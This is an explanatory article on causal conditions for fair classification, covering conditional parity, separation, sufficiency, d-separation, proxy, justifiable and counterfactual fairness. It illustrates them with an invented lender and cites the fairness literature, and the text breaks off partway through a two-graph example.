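# Causal conditions for fair classification and how conditional independence is tested

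## Protected attributes, conditional independence and causal graphs

Algorithmic fairness is the study of whether automated decisions treat groups of people, such as women and men, as they should. Much of it concerns classifiers, which are programs that use facts about a person to assign a category, such as "approve" or "refuse". One family of proposals defines fairness through cause and effect, so that a classifier is fair when a characteristic such as sex or race does not influence its decisions, except through routes that people accept as legitimate. Nobody can see this influence directly in records of past decisions, but many causal conditions imply a statistical pattern, called conditional independence, that statisticians can look for in data. The terms used to describe these ideas come from probability and the theory of causal graphs, and an invented lender can illustrate all of them.

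### An invented lender

The lender has a file on 2,000 past borrowers, half of them men and half women, and runs a new classifier on the file before using it on real applicants. The protected attribute, A, is the characteristic on which decisions should not wrongly depend, in this case sex. The features, X, are the inputs available to the classifier, which are income, existing debts and first name. The target, Y, is the recorded outcome that the lender trains the classifier to predict, which is whether the borrower repaid. The classifier's output, R, is its prediction or decision, either approve or refuse.

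W stands for an allowed variable, one through which people accept the protected attribute's influence on the decision. Other names for it are resolving, admissible, explanatory or legitimate variable. For example, if women in the data earn less than men, and the classifier approves fewer women for that reason alone, anyone who accepts income as an allowed variable will not consider the gap unfair. First name carries information about sex but has no bearing on repayment, which makes it a proxy, a variable that should not itself influence the decision.

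A dependence between A and Y is a fact about the borrowers and whoever kept their records, while a dependence between A and R is a fact about the classifier. The two are easy to confuse because the classifier is meant to make R match Y. Suppose branch staff recorded a man's late payment as a default after ninety days, but a woman's after only thirty. The recorded Y would then differ from the outcome of real interest, and it would depend on sex even among people with the same income and payment habits. A classifier that received only income and debts could still approve men and women alike at each income. One that also received first names would probably learn the staff's different treatment of men and women, because names would help to predict the recorded Y.

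### Conditional independence, checked by hand

Two variables are independent when knowing one tells you nothing about the other. They are conditionally independent given a third when this holds among people who share a value of the third. For the lender the definition is a factorisation:

P(A, R | W) = P(A | W) × P(R | W), for every value of W.

The shorthand is A ⊥ R | W. An equivalent reading is that, once income is known, the approval rate is the same for men and women. These are the invented counts:

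| Income (W) | Sex (A) | Borrowers | Approved | Approved and repaid | Refused by the classifier, but repaid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Men | 200 | 40 | 32 | 80 |
| Low | Women | 600 | 120 | 96 | 240 |
| High | Men | 800 | 560 | 504 | 168 |
| High | Women | 400 | 280 | 252 | 84 |
| All | Men | 1,000 | 600 | 536 | 248 |
| All | Women | 1,000 | 400 | 348 | 324 |

In the whole file, half the borrowers are women and the classifier approves half of all borrowers. If sex and decision were independent, approved women would make up 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of the file. They make up 400 of the 2,000 borrowers, or 20%, so sex and decision are dependent.

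Now take the 800 low-income borrowers. Women are 75% of them, the approval rate is 160 of 800, or 20%, and the product is 15%. Approved women number 120 of 800, which is exactly 15%. Among the 1,200 high-income borrowers, women are a third and the approval rate is 70%; the product is 23.3%, and so is the actual share, 280 of 1,200. Within each income band the dependence has gone. (Real counts never match this neatly, which is why anyone working with a sample needs a statistical test.)

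Decisions can also be independent of sex overall but depend on it within each income group. Suppose the lender switches to a second classifier, which approves 10% of low-income men, 30% of low-income women, 60% of high-income men and 80% of high-income women. Each sex receives 500 approvals, so sex and decision are independent overall, but at each income a woman's chance of approval is 20 percentage points higher than a man's. Ritov, Sun and Zhao (2017), in *On conditional parity as a notion of non-discrimination in machine learning*, point out that neither kind of independence implies the other. They use the real example of Berkeley's 1973 graduate admissions, where a gap in men's favour disappeared when admissions were compared within departments. For the same reason, Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, objects to audits that measure only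 overall dependence, because an auditor may blame a system for a gap that a task-relevant feature such as education explains, or miss a gap between people whose relevant features are identical.

### Four group criteria

Most statistical definitions of fairness are independence statements about A, R, Y and W. The table lists the four that matter most here, and the last column shows how each applies to the first classifier.

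| Criterion | Statement | What it requires of the lender | First classifier (men, women) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | R ⊥ A | Approve the same share of men and women. | Fails: 60%, 40% |
| Conditional parity | R ⊥ A \| W | Approve the same share of men and women at each income. | Holds: 20%, 20% at low income; 70%, 70% at high |
| Separation | R ⊥ A \| Y | Approve the same share of men and women among those who repay, and again among those who default. | Fails: 68%, 52% of repayers; 30%, 16% of defaulters |
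| Sufficiency | Y ⊥ A \| R | Make sure that approved men and approved women repay equally often, and likewise the refused. | Fails: 89%, 87% of the approved; 62%, 54% of the refused |

So a single classifier can pass one criterion and fail the other three, with no error in the arithmetic.

*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) introduced separation, under the name equalized odds, as a replacement for demographic parity. The paper raises two objections to demographic parity. First, a lender can satisfy it by approving qualified applicants in one group and unqualified applicants in the other, as long as the approval rates match. Second, when repayment rates differ between groups, it rules out a perfect predictor (R = Y), which separation always allows. The paper also proposes a weaker version of separation, equal opportunity, which applies only to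 people with the good outcome, so that those who will repay have the same chance of a loan whatever their group.

Demographic parity, conditional parity and separation have the same form and differ only in what is held fixed (nothing, W or Y), and Ritov and colleagues treat them that way. If a score satisfies any of the three, so does every decision that the lender computes from the score alone, for instance by approving everyone above a common cut-off. This is not true of sufficiency, which has Y on the left and R among the variables held fixed. A credit score of 700 may correspond to the same chance of repayment for both sexes, but if the men above the cut-off tend to have higher scores than the women above it, approved men will repay more often than approved women.

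Some papers use "calibration" to mean sufficiency. Baer, Gilbert and Wells (2019) explain in *Fairness criteria through the lens of directed acyclic graphical models* that calibration by group requires more than sufficiency: of the people in each group who receive a predicted probability of 0.8, 80% must repay. When the groups' repayment rates differ, separation and sufficiency cannot both hold except in special cases.

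Conditional parity depends heavily on which variables go into W. Ritov and colleagues give the example of American car insurers, who have charged more in mostly minority neighbourhoods. Zip code is a good proxy for race in a segregated city, but if W includes it, an insurer can use it in any way and still satisfy conditional parity. *Machine learning fairness notions*, a survey from 2020, warns that a decision-maker can game the criterion this way and recommends that domain experts or lawyers choose the legitimate variables. Even experts may disagree. In *Fair Data Pre-Processing with Imperfect Attribute Space*, Zheng, Jiang and Tan (2026) imagine a town that depends on one large factory. After news that the factory will close, zip code helps predict default even when current wealth is known, but it is still correlated with race. Whether it belongs in W depends on what people should accept,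 which the lender's data can't determine.

### Causal graphs and d-separation

None of the four criteria mentions causes. A causal graph adds them. It is a diagram in which an arrow from one variable to another means a direct causal influence, and in which no chain of arrows leads back to its start. For the first classifier, which uses income and debts and ignores first names, the graph has these arrows:

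- sex → income and sex → first name
- income → decision and debts → decision
- income → repayment and debts → repayment

Missing arrows are also assumptions, often stronger ones than the arrows drawn. In this graph, sex has no influence on debts, and only income and debts affect both the decision and repayment. There is also no arrow from decision to repayment, because the lender ran the classifier on loans that borrowers had already repaid or failed to repay.

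A graph of this kind implies that the joint distribution breaks up into one factor per variable, each conditional only on the variables with arrows into it. That is the Markov condition. Writing N for first name and D for debts:

P(A, D, N, W, R, Y) = P(A) P(D) P(N | A) P(W | A) P(R | W, D) P(Y | W, D).

Which independences follow from a graph depends on the paths between its variables. A path is any connected sequence of arrows, regardless of their direction. A variable in the middle of a path has one of three roles. A mediator lies on a causal path, as income does in sex → income → decision. A confounder is a common cause, as debts are in decision ← debts → repayment. A collider is a common effect, as repayment is in income → repayment ← debts. The same variable can have different roles on different paths. For example, income mediates between sex and the decision, and it is also a common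 cause of the decision and repayment.

Holding a mediator or a confounder fixed blocks the path through it. A path through a collider is already blocked, and holding the collider or one of its effects fixed opens it. In an extreme example, borrowers default exactly when their income is low or their debts are heavy. Income and debts are independent across all borrowers, half of whom have low incomes and half of whom have heavy debts. Among defaulters, however, income and debts are strongly related. Every defaulter with a high income has heavy debts, since nothing else could have caused the default, but only half of the defaulters with a low income do.

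The rule called d-separation puts this together. If the variables held fixed block every path between two others, those two are independent given the variables held fixed. In the lender's graph there are two paths from sex to the decision:

1. sex → income → decision
2. sex → income → repayment ← debts → decision

The first path is open when nothing is held fixed, so the graph does not guarantee demographic parity. Holding income fixed blocks both paths, so conditional parity holds, as the counts showed. Holding repayment fixed leaves the first path open and opens the second at its collider, so the graph does not guarantee separation. It does not guarantee sufficiency either, because holding the decision fixed does not block the path sex → income → repayment.

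Which fairness criteria hold depends on the features the classifier uses. If it used debts alone, sex and decision would be independent overall, because the only path between them runs through the collider. Holding repayment fixed would open that path and could break separation, even though debts are unrelated to sex. Baer and colleagues find the same in their own loan graph, where the harmless feature is the interest rate, and take it as a reason to distrust separation whenever the features are causes of the target. If the classifier used first names alone, the path sex → first name → decision would stay open at every income, and conditional parity would ordinarily fail. Hair colour has the same role in their graph, and predicting from it is in effect predicting from a noisy copy of race.

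### Observing a value and setting it

Causal questions concern what would happen if somebody changed something. The notation for this is the do-operator, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced. The conditional probability P(Y | N = n) is the distribution of repayment among people observed to have the name n, while P(Y | do(N = n)) is the distribution if someone gave everybody that name. On the graph, the do-operator deletes every arrow into N, fixes its value at n, and leaves everything else unchanged.

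The lender's file shows how much the two can differ. Suppose every first name in it reveals the borrower's sex. Of the 1,000 people with women's names, 672 (67.2%) repaid. If someone had given all 2,000 borrowers women's names before they took out their loans, the repayment rate would have been that of the whole file, 1,456 of 2,000 (72.8%). This is because an assigned name carries no information about sex, and so none about income.

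No arrow points into sex in this graph, so the approval rate among women equals the rate under do(A = woman), and both are 40%. Selection into the file could make the two rates differ. If the lender had earlier lent to men with any level of debt but only to women with light debts, being in the file would be a common effect, or collider, of sex and debts. Studying only the file would then condition on that collider, which would link sex to debts, and so to the decision, by a non-causal path. Zheng and colleagues use a definition of fairness stated in terms of the do-operator. It requires that once the admissible attributes are set by intervention, alone or with other features, changing the protected attribute does not change the distribution of decisions.

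### Faithfulness, positivity and the source of the graph

Under the Markov condition, two variables are independent if they are d-separated, meaning that every path between them is blocked. An open path does not guarantee dependence, because two influences may cancel. In a numerical example from Baer and colleagues, raising one variable by a unit raises a second by 3 and a third by 2. A fourth variable falls by 2 for each unit of the second and rises by 3 for each unit of the third, so the total effect on the fourth is −6 + 6 = 0. Faithfulness is the assumption that no such cancellation occurs, so that the only independences in the data are those the graph implies. Inferring the absence of an open path from an independence in the data requires this assumption.

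Baer and colleagues add that exact cancellation is unusual unless somebody has carefully constructed the variables to produce it. This exception is important for fairness because engineers do build classifiers to equalise rates between groups, as in the lender's second classifier. Men in the file are 40 points more likely than women to have a high income, and a high income adds 50 points to the chance of approval. The resulting 20-point advantage for men exactly offsets the 20-point bonus for women. Sex therefore influences the decision by two routes, even though the overall approval rates are the same for men and women.

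Positivity requires every group to occur at every value of the variables held fixed. If the file contained no low-income men, there would be no approval rate to compare with that of low-income women, so conditional parity could not be checked in that income band. Adding first name to W would cause the same problem at almost every value, since the file would contain, for example, no men called Maria and no women called Peter. Finely measured variables cause a milder form of the problem, since the file may contain only one borrower, or none, with an income of exactly £31,407.

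The lender's graph was correct because the example was invented. With real data, someone has to supply the graph, and the data alone usually don't determine every arrow because different graphs can imply the same independences. *Fairness under Graph Uncertainty* (2026) uses three standard research datasets, including German credit records and the Adult dataset, which covers 48,842 people and their incomes. The true graph is unknown for all three, so the paper's experiments rely on graphs that earlier researchers drew from domain knowledge or learned from data. *Causal Humility* (2026) compares the graphs that three algorithms learned from the same features of the Adult data, and reports no pathway from race, sex, age or marital status to income that is fully directed in all three.

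## Theory: which causal conditions imply an independence that data can show

Anyone with the training data can test for an independence before a classifier is trained. *Measuring Database Unfairness via Dependency Quantification Under Differential Privacy* (2026), for example, defines a fairness criterion for a database as the independence of a protected attribute and an outcome given an admissible attribute. The version most directly relevant to prediction is A ⊥ Y | X, which conditions on all the features.

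### Independence in the training data

The factorisation for A ⊥ Y | X is

P(A, Y | X) = P(A | X) × P(Y | X).

Dividing both sides by P(A | X) gives

P(Y | X, A) = P(Y | X).

For the lender, the left side is the chance of repayment given an applicant's features and sex, and the right side is the chance given the features alone. The most accurate classifier depends only on the chance of repayment. If wrong approvals and wrong refusals are equally bad, it approves everyone whose chance is above 50%. Since the two sides are equal, adding sex to the inputs cannot improve it.

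This result applies to the best possible predictor, which a real classifier may not match. A model too simple to represent how income affects repayment may predict more accurately if it also uses sex, even though sex would not help a better model.

The independence also does not rule out influence through the features. In the loan graph that Baer and colleagues draw, race affects credit rating and credit rating affects repayment. Once the rating is known, race does not help predict repayment, so A ⊥ Y | X holds, but a predictor based on the rating will still favour one group. Whether that is fair depends on whether credit rating is an allowed variable. *Identifying the desert decision rule to assess and achieve fairness* (2026) starts from the possibility that the recorded decisions used as the target are themselves unfair. A classifier that predicts unfair decisions accurately will repeat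 them.

The most awkward case is when the features reveal the protected attribute, because A ⊥ Y | X then holds trivially. In the earlier example, branch staff recorded women's late payments as defaults sooner than men's. If the features are only income and debts, the independence fails, although this list is harmless. If they also include first names, and every name reveals the borrower's sex, there is no positivity and the independence holds, even though the best predictor now uses names to reproduce the staff's bias.

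A failure of the independence doesn't prove unfairness either. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) describes a car insurer that wants to predict accidents. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and prefer red cars. Members of one race also prefer red cars, but they are no more aggressive and have no more accidents than anyone else. Suppose, with invented numbers, that U is aggressiveness, A is 1 for members of that race and 0 for others, and the redness of a car is X = U + 2A. The expected number of accidents is proportional to U, which equals X − 2A.

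Race and accidents are independent overall. Among drivers of equally red cars, however, members of the red-preferring race are less aggressive, so race helps to predict accidents and A ⊥ Y | X fails. An insurer that prices by colour alone will overcharge these drivers. Using race as well is fairer, because the insurer can then subtract the effect of race on colour and recover U.

### Why the same test on a classifier is empty

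It may seem natural to run the same test on the classifier's output, and ask whether R ⊥ A | X. If the classifier never receives A, the answer is always yes. Its output is a function of the features, R = f(X), so among people with identical features everybody gets the same decision:

P(R = r | X = x, A = a) = 1 if f(x) = r, and 0 otherwise.

The value a does not appear on the right, so R cannot depend on it. This also holds for a randomized classifier if the randomness is unrelated to A. A lender that approved everyone with a man's name and rejected everyone with a woman's name would pass.

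Tschantz (2022) points out in *What is Proxy Discrimination?* that when X contains all of a model's inputs, observing them and setting them give the same distribution of R: P(R | X = x) = P(R | do(X = x)). This is not generally true of a single input or a subset. The test therefore shows only that the classifier has no relevant input besides X, which its owner already knows.

Ferrara considers an outside auditor of hiring and credit rankings who has the features, the protected attributes and the final ranking, but not the function that produced it. If people with identical features are ranked differently according to their group, the system must be using the protected attribute itself or something correlated with it that the auditor has not recorded. Ferrara's method, CONDOR, tests for this remaining dependence between rank and group. The same problem arises with human decision-makers, since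 nobody has a full list of what influenced them.

The other way to make the test informative is to hold only the allowed features fixed, which makes it a test of conditional parity.

### The main causal conditions

The conditions below differ in the routes they forbid. The last column applies each one to the lender's original classifier, which uses income and debts. Income is the allowed variable, and first name (N) is the proxy.

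| Condition | Requirement | Original classifier |
|---|---|---|
| No direct effect | No arrow runs from A to R in a graph that includes the mediators. | Holds |
| No unresolved discrimination | Every directed path from A to R passes through an allowed variable. | Holds |
| No proxy discrimination | P(R \| do(N = n)) is the same for every n. | Holds |
| Interventional fairness | P(R \| do(A = a), do(K = k)) is the same for every a, whatever set of other variables K is. | Fails |
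| Justifiable fairness | The same, but only for sets K that contain all the allowed variables. | Holds |
| Counterfactual fairness | For a person with given A and X, the distribution of R would be the same under any other value of A. | Fails |

*Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla et al., 2017) introduced unresolved discrimination and proxy discrimination. Unresolved discrimination is a sceptical condition under which every directed path from A is suspect unless an allowed variable lies on it. A directed path follows the arrows forwards, as in sex → income → decision. The absence of unresolved discrimination is a causal counterpart of demographic parity if no variable is allowed, and of separation if only the target is allowed. Neither counterpart is equivalent to the independence it resembles, because a common cause can make A and R dependent without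 any directed path between them.

Proxy discrimination starts from the opposite presumption, that A's influence on the decision is acceptable unless it passes through a proxy. One practical reason to focus on proxies is that experimenters cannot assign a person's sex or race, but they can easily change the name on an application.

Leaving the proxy out of the inputs is enough if it does not affect any of the other features. Otherwise it may not be. Suppose that employers are less likely to hire people with women's names, and that such a name costs a person two years of employment on average. Let N be 1 for a woman's name and 0 for a man's, let A be 1 for women and 0 for men, and let

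years employed = 10 − 2N − A + chance.

If a lender scores people by years employed, without using their names, changing someone's name at birth would still change their score by two points. For linear models of this kind, Kilbertus and colleagues derive a remedy, which is to give the classifier the proxy (here the name, N) so that it can cancel the name's effect. The corrected score is years employed + 2N, which equals 10 − A + chance. Women still score one point lower on average, because this condition permits effects of gender that don't pass through the name.

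Among women and among men, the corrected score is independent of the proxy, the name (R ⊥ N | A). An auditor could check this only if some women had men's names or some men had women's names. The corrected score fails demographic parity, but avoiding proxy discrimination, as defined, does not require demographic parity.

### Interventional and justifiable fairness

Salimi, Rodriguez and colleagues (*Capuchin*, 2019) object that intervening on the proxy alone can miss discrimination that runs in opposite directions and cancels out. In their example, one department admits only qualified men and another admits only qualified women, and applicants choose between the two without regard to sex. Overall, men and women have the same chance of admission. Changing everyone's recorded sex would leave the admission rate unchanged, so the college shows no proxy discrimination when the proxy is sex itself.

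Interventional fairness detects the problem because it also fixes other variables. If everyone had to apply to the department that admits only men, half the men would get in and none of the women. But the condition is very strict, since it forbids any influence of sex, even through the choice of department. Justifiable fairness relaxes it by considering only interventions that fix all the allowed variables, alone or together with other variables. This is the do-operator definition that Zheng and colleagues use.

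Salimi and colleagues prove that a classifier is justifiably fair if every directed path from A to R goes through an allowed variable. Under faithfulness, the converse is also true, so justifiable fairness is equivalent to having no unresolved discrimination.

It does not amount to conditional parity, as two invented colleges show. In both, department is the allowed variable.

| | Department A: men, women admitted | Department B: men, women admitted | Whole college: men, women admitted |
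|---|---|---|---|
| College I | 80%, 20% | 20%, 80% | 32%, 32% |
| College II | 100%, 80% | 44.4%, 20% | 50%, 50% |

College I selects applicants by their hobbies. Sex influences hobbies, and hobbies are not an allowed variable. The college satisfies demographic parity but fails conditional parity and justifiable fairness. College II admits every qualified applicant and nobody else, and half of each sex is qualified. It also fails conditional parity, although sex influences its decisions only through department, if at all.

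The gap in College II comes from who applies where. Out of every 100 men, 10 apply to department A and 90 to B, and all 10 in A and 40 in B are qualified. Out of every 100 women, 50 apply to each department, and 40 in A and 10 in B are qualified. Qualification affects both the choice of department and the decision, so department is a collider on the path sex → department ← qualification → decision, and holding department fixed opens that path. If an intervention sent everyone to department A, half of each sex would get in. The absence of unfair paths therefore implies conditional parity only when the allowed variable has no common cause with the decision, or when the comparison also holds that common cause fixed.

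### Counterfactual fairness

The conditions so far concern groups. Counterfactual fairness concerns one person, and asks what the decision would have been if that person's protected attribute had been different. In the notation of Kusner and colleagues, R with the subscript A ← a′ is the prediction after setting A to a′, and the requirement is that

P(R_{A←a} = r | X = x, A = a) = P(R_{A←a′} = r | X = x, A = a)

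for every prediction r and every possible a′. Both sides describe people who actually have A = a and X = x.

Computing the right side takes three steps, and it requires an equation for each variable as well as the arrows. In the lender's file, 80% of men and 40% of women have high incomes. Suppose that a background factor U, spread evenly between 0 and 1, determines income, so that a man's income is high when U is above 0.2 and a woman's when U is above 0.6. Take the low-income women:

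1. Abduction uses what is known about a person to infer the background factors. For these women, U lies somewhere between 0 and 0.6.
2. Action sets the protected attribute to its other value, which here means using the men's equation for income.
3. Prediction works out the consequences. Two-thirds of these women have U above 0.2, and as men they would have had high incomes.

The classifier approves 20% of people with low incomes and 70% of people with high incomes. It therefore approves 20% of these women, but would have approved 1/3 × 20% + 2/3 × 70%, or about 53%, had they been men. It satisfies conditional parity but is not counterfactually fair. People who accept the use of income will not object to this, and Kusner and colleagues also describe path-specific versions of counterfactual fairness that permit some causal paths.

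The simplest way to satisfy the condition is to use only variables that A does not affect, directly or indirectly. A classifier based on debts alone would qualify, and so would an insurer's estimate of aggressiveness in the red car example.

The counterfactual can be ambiguous. Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, imagine a Black defendant called Bob. If Bob were White, his parents might be White too, or the change might go back further, and he might have grown up in the same neighbourhood or a different one. Anthis and Veitch don't settle which of these the counterfactual means.

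The formula also compares probabilities, so it can hold even when sex changes individual decisions, as long as those changes balance out. Salimi and colleagues imagine a college that tosses an unrecorded coin for each applicant, admitting men on heads and women on tails. Half of each sex gets in, so the formula holds, but every applicant would have received the opposite decision had their sex been different.

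### Four versions of "no direct effect"

Of all these conditions, the absence of a direct effect has the closest link to a single test. Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data*, study a graph with three variables: sex affects the choice of department, and both may affect admission. They assume at first that none of the three shares an unrecorded common cause with another, and that nothing about the applicants affected whether they got into the dataset. Writing A for sex, W for department and R for the admission decision, they define four versions of fairness:

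- Observational: at each department, men and women have the same admission rate, which is conditional parity, R ⊥ A | W.
- Interventional: if someone assigned every applicant to department w, also assigning sex would not change the admission rate, whatever w is.
- Counterfactual: for every applicant, at any fixed department, changing sex would not change the decision.
- Graphical: there is no arrow from sex to admission.

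The counterfactual and graphical versions are equivalent in this setting. They imply the interventional version, which implies the observational one. With positivity, the interventional and observational versions are also equivalent.

Although some versions are stricter than others, Bhadane and colleagues prove that all four allow exactly the same distributions of observed data. The reason is short. If R ⊥ A | W holds, the joint distribution can be written as

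P(A, W, R) = P(A) P(W | A) P(R | W),

and a model in which sex has no arrow to admission can generate any distribution of this form. So whenever the data satisfy conditional parity, some model that is fair by the strictest standard fits them perfectly. No test on these data can separate the four versions, and the test for each is a test of conditional parity.

Rejecting independence is therefore more informative than failing to reject it. If men and women in the same department truly have different admission rates, the process is unfair by all four standards. If the rates are equal, the process is fair by the observational standard but may still fail the other three. Two examples show how this can happen.

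In one example, sex and department are each coded 0 or 1, and every applicant has a hidden fair coin flip. An applicant is admitted on heads if the two codes match and on tails if they differ. Every applicant has a 50% chance of admission, so conditional parity holds. But changing an applicant's sex while keeping the department the same always reverses the decision, so the example violates faithfulness.

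The other example violates positivity. All the applicants are men applying to the same department, which admits few of them. The department's rule would admit most women, but no woman has applied, so nothing in the records can contradict independence.

The test has to compare the sexes within each department, because an average can hide differences. The natural direct effect is a common summary that imagines applicants keeping their choice of department while their sex changes. With positivity it equals

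Σ_w [P(R = 1 | W = w, A = a′) − P(R = 1 | W = w, A = a)] × P(W = w | A = a).

Conditional parity makes every term zero, so it implies that there is no natural direct effect. The converse is false because the terms can also add up to zero when one department favours men and another favours women.

All this depends on the mediator and the decision having no unrecorded common cause. If they have one, conditional parity is no longer the right test. In College II, for example, qualification would be such a cause if nobody had recorded it.

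### A sufficient condition that needs no graph

Justifiable fairness is defined by interventions, and working out their effects normally requires a causal graph. Salimi and colleagues found a condition on the training data that guarantees justifiable fairness without the graph, though someone still has to sort the variables into allowed and not allowed.

The Markov boundary of a variable is the smallest set of other variables that makes it independent of all the rest. If the Markov boundary of the decision contains only allowed variables, the decision process is justifiably fair. The proof assumes that the data satisfy the Markov condition for some causal graph, but it does not require knowing the graph or assuming faithfulness.

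To turn this into a condition on the training data, Salimi and colleagues assume a "reasonable" classifier, one whose outputs follow the recorded target closely: P(R = 1 | X = x) ≈ P(Y = 1 | X = x). Such a classifier is justifiably fair if either of these holds:

- Given the allowed features that it uses, the target is independent of the other features that it uses.
- The classifier uses all the allowed variables, and given these, the target is independent of every variable that is not allowed.

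The logic is similar to that of A ⊥ Y | X. If the forbidden features do not help to predict the target once the allowed ones are known, an accurate classifier does not need them. But the forbidden features are now tested for independence from the target, whereas before they were part of X. If the lender allows income and debts but not first names (N), the condition is Y ⊥ N | income, debts. If staff recorded women's defaults sooner, names help to predict the recorded target, and the condition fails, as it should. Including names in X, as before, would have hidden the problem.

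The condition is sufficient but not necessary. If the lender forgot to list debts as allowed, the condition would fail, because debts help to predict repayment at a given income. The classifier would still be justifiably fair, since sex does not affect debts. The condition also guarantees fairness only if the classifier is reasonable. A lender that ignored its training data and refused all women would be unfair even if the data satisfied the condition.

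A developer can apply the result by dropping every forbidden feature, which satisfies the first form automatically but may reduce accuracy, or by altering the data until the second form holds, as the Capuchin system does. *Data Management for Causal Algorithmic Fairness* (Salimi, Howe and Suciu, 2019) explains the approach by treating a missing arrow as an independence. For instance, removing the arrow from hobbies to admission in College I corresponds to making admission independent of sex and hobbies given department.

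*CausalPre* (2025) states a related result in terms of a graph. If every causal path from the protected attribute to the recorded target includes an allowed variable, any reasonable classifier trained on the data is justifiably fair. The red car example shows why hidden common causes matter here. The path condition is met because no causal path runs from race to accidents. But aggressiveness is an unrecorded cause of both colour and accidents, and an accurate classifier trained on colour alone will be influenced by race. The independence condition is safer in this case because it fails, since colour helps to predict accidents and is not an allowed variable.

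### Three graphs that connect counterfactual and group fairness

Anthis and Veitch show that the independence that matches counterfactual fairness depends on why the protected attribute A and the target Y are related in the data. They divide the features into a part that A affects and a part, X*, that it does not. A counterfactually fair classifier can use only X*, so whether it satisfies a given group criterion depends on the paths that connect A, X* and Y.

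They make three assumptions:

- Nothing in the graph causes A.
- The association between A and Y is "purely spurious", which means that Y ⊥ X | X*, A. Once the protected attribute is known, X* contains everything that the features can contribute to predicting the target.
- Faithfulness holds among A, Y and the part of the features that the classifier uses.

The first graph represents measurement error in the target. In their example, a court wants to predict who will commit a crime, but its records show only crimes that somebody reported and prosecuted. Race does not affect offending here, but it does affect the chance of prosecution. The path between X* and A is

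X* → offending → recorded target ← race.

The recorded target is a collider, so it blocks the path between X* and race. X* is therefore independent of race, and a classifier that uses only X* satisfies demographic parity. The classifier does not satisfy separation, because holding the recorded target fixed would open the path. It also fails sufficiency, because race directly affects the recorded target.

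In the second graph, the target and the protected attribute both affect who gets into the dataset. Medical records are an example: people with a disease are more likely to have laboratory tests, and so are people of higher socioeconomic status. Everyone in the dataset has had the tests, so selection is a collider that the data have already held fixed. The open path is

X* — disease → selection ← status,

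where the line between X* and disease means that either may cause the other. Demographic parity fails along this path. Holding the disease fixed blocks it, so counterfactual fairness matches separation.

Selection can also depend on the features, as it does in the third graph. A bank has repayment records only for its own customers, and both their finances and their protected attribute influenced whether they chose that bank. The path is now

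repayment ← X* → selection ← protected attribute.

Holding X* fixed blocks it, so Y ⊥ A | X*, and counterfactual fairness matches sufficiency.

In each case, counterfactual fairness and the group criterion imply each other. If a classifier used features that A affects, an open path would run from A through those features to the decision, and by faithfulness the group criterion would fail. An auditor who knew which graph was correct could therefore test counterfactual fairness by testing an ordinary independence. Anthis and Veitch report experiments on altered Adult data whose results agree with all three equivalences.

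Y ⊥ A | X* does not always imply sufficiency, Y ⊥ A | R, when R contains less information than X*. Sufficiency does hold if R is a score equal to the chance of repayment given X*, but a yes-or-no decision can violate it even if the decision uses only X*. Suppose that people with good financial records repay 90% of the time and people with middling records 70%, whatever their sex, and that the bank approves both. If selection leaves three good records for every middling one among men, and the reverse among women, approved men will repay 85% of the time and approved women 75%.

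### How the match fails without the assumptions

The assumption of a purely spurious association is strong for lending because it rules out any mediator among the features, such as income in sex → income → repayment. In the earlier extreme case, borrowers default exactly when their income is low or their debts are heavy. Suppose half of each sex has heavy debts, and the classifier approves everyone whose debts are light. The classifier is counterfactually fair because it uses neither income nor names, and sex does not affect debts.

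Suppose also that the lender kept more records of defaulters than of repayers, and more so for women. This is selection on the target, where counterfactual fairness should match separation. These are the figures per 1,000 men and per 1,000 women before selection:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Low income | 200 | 600 |
| Defaulted | 600 | 800 |
| Defaulted, but approved by the classifier | 100 | 300 |
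| Share of defaulters approved | 17% | 38% |

Selection by sex and repayment changes how many defaulters of each sex are in the file, but not the share of each group that the classifier approves. Separation therefore fails, and an auditor who relied on the match would wrongly conclude that the classifier was counterfactually unfair. If income were unrelated to sex, the two shares would be equal.

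A counterfactually fair classifier can violate demographic parity if it uses causes of the protected attribute. For example, a mother's race affects her child's race but is not an effect of it, so a classifier can use the mother's race and remain counterfactually fair. Its decisions will still depend statistically on the child's race. Kusner and colleagues reply that the problem is the choice of protected attributes, and that anyone who protects race should also protect the mother's race.

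Faithfulness matters most for inferring counterfactual fairness from an independence. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argued that counterfactual fairness and demographic parity are essentially equivalent. Silva (2024), one of the four people who proposed counterfactual fairness, answered with a counterexample in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*.

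The counterexample is a standardised score, R = (X − μ_A)/σ_A, where μ_A and σ_A are the mean and standard deviation of a person's own group. Suppose men average 60 on a test and women 50, and scores in both groups are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10. A woman with 60 and a man with 70 both receive a standardised score of 1. The standardised scores have the same distribution for both sexes, so demographic parity holds. The direct use of A in the formula cancels the effect of A on the test result.

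Whether the score is counterfactually fair depends on what the woman who scored 60 would have scored as a man. If one background factor determines a person's result under either sex, she would have scored 70, her standardised score would still have been 1, and the score is fair to her. But the two results may be less closely related. If their correlation is ρ, her standardised score as a man would have had mean ρ and variance 1 − ρ². Nobody takes the test both as a woman and as a man, so the observed scores are the same whatever ρ is. Silva concludes that demographic parity can imply counterfactual fairness, but only under strong causal assumptions, such as a single background factor that works the same way for everyone.

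## Theory: causal questions that observed data cannot settle

Silva's counterexample depends on ρ, a number that no set of records contains. Kilbertus and colleagues prove a broader limit, which applies to all criteria they call observational. A criterion is observational if it depends only on the joint distribution of the protected attribute, the features, the target and the prediction, which is all that anyone could learn from an unlimited number of records. Demographic parity, conditional parity, separation and sufficiency are all observational. No observational criterion can in general determine whether the most accurate predictor shows unresolved discrimination, meaning that the protected attribute influences it by a route that does not pass through the allowed variables. The same is true of the most accurate predictor that satisfies separation.

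The qualifier "in general" is needed because the proof is a pair of examples. They rule out a criterion that works for every distribution, but not one that works for many of them.

### Two graphs with the same distribution

The two graphs come from Hardt and colleagues' paper on equalized odds. The lending example below is invented, but its equations are those of Kilbertus and colleagues. A lender codes its two groups of applicants as +1 and −1, and codes repayment as +1 and default as −1. Income and credit record are on a standardised scale, and income is the allowed variable.

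- In the income-first graph, group affects income and income affects repayment. A credit bureau then rates each person's income relative to their group, so income and group both affect the credit record.
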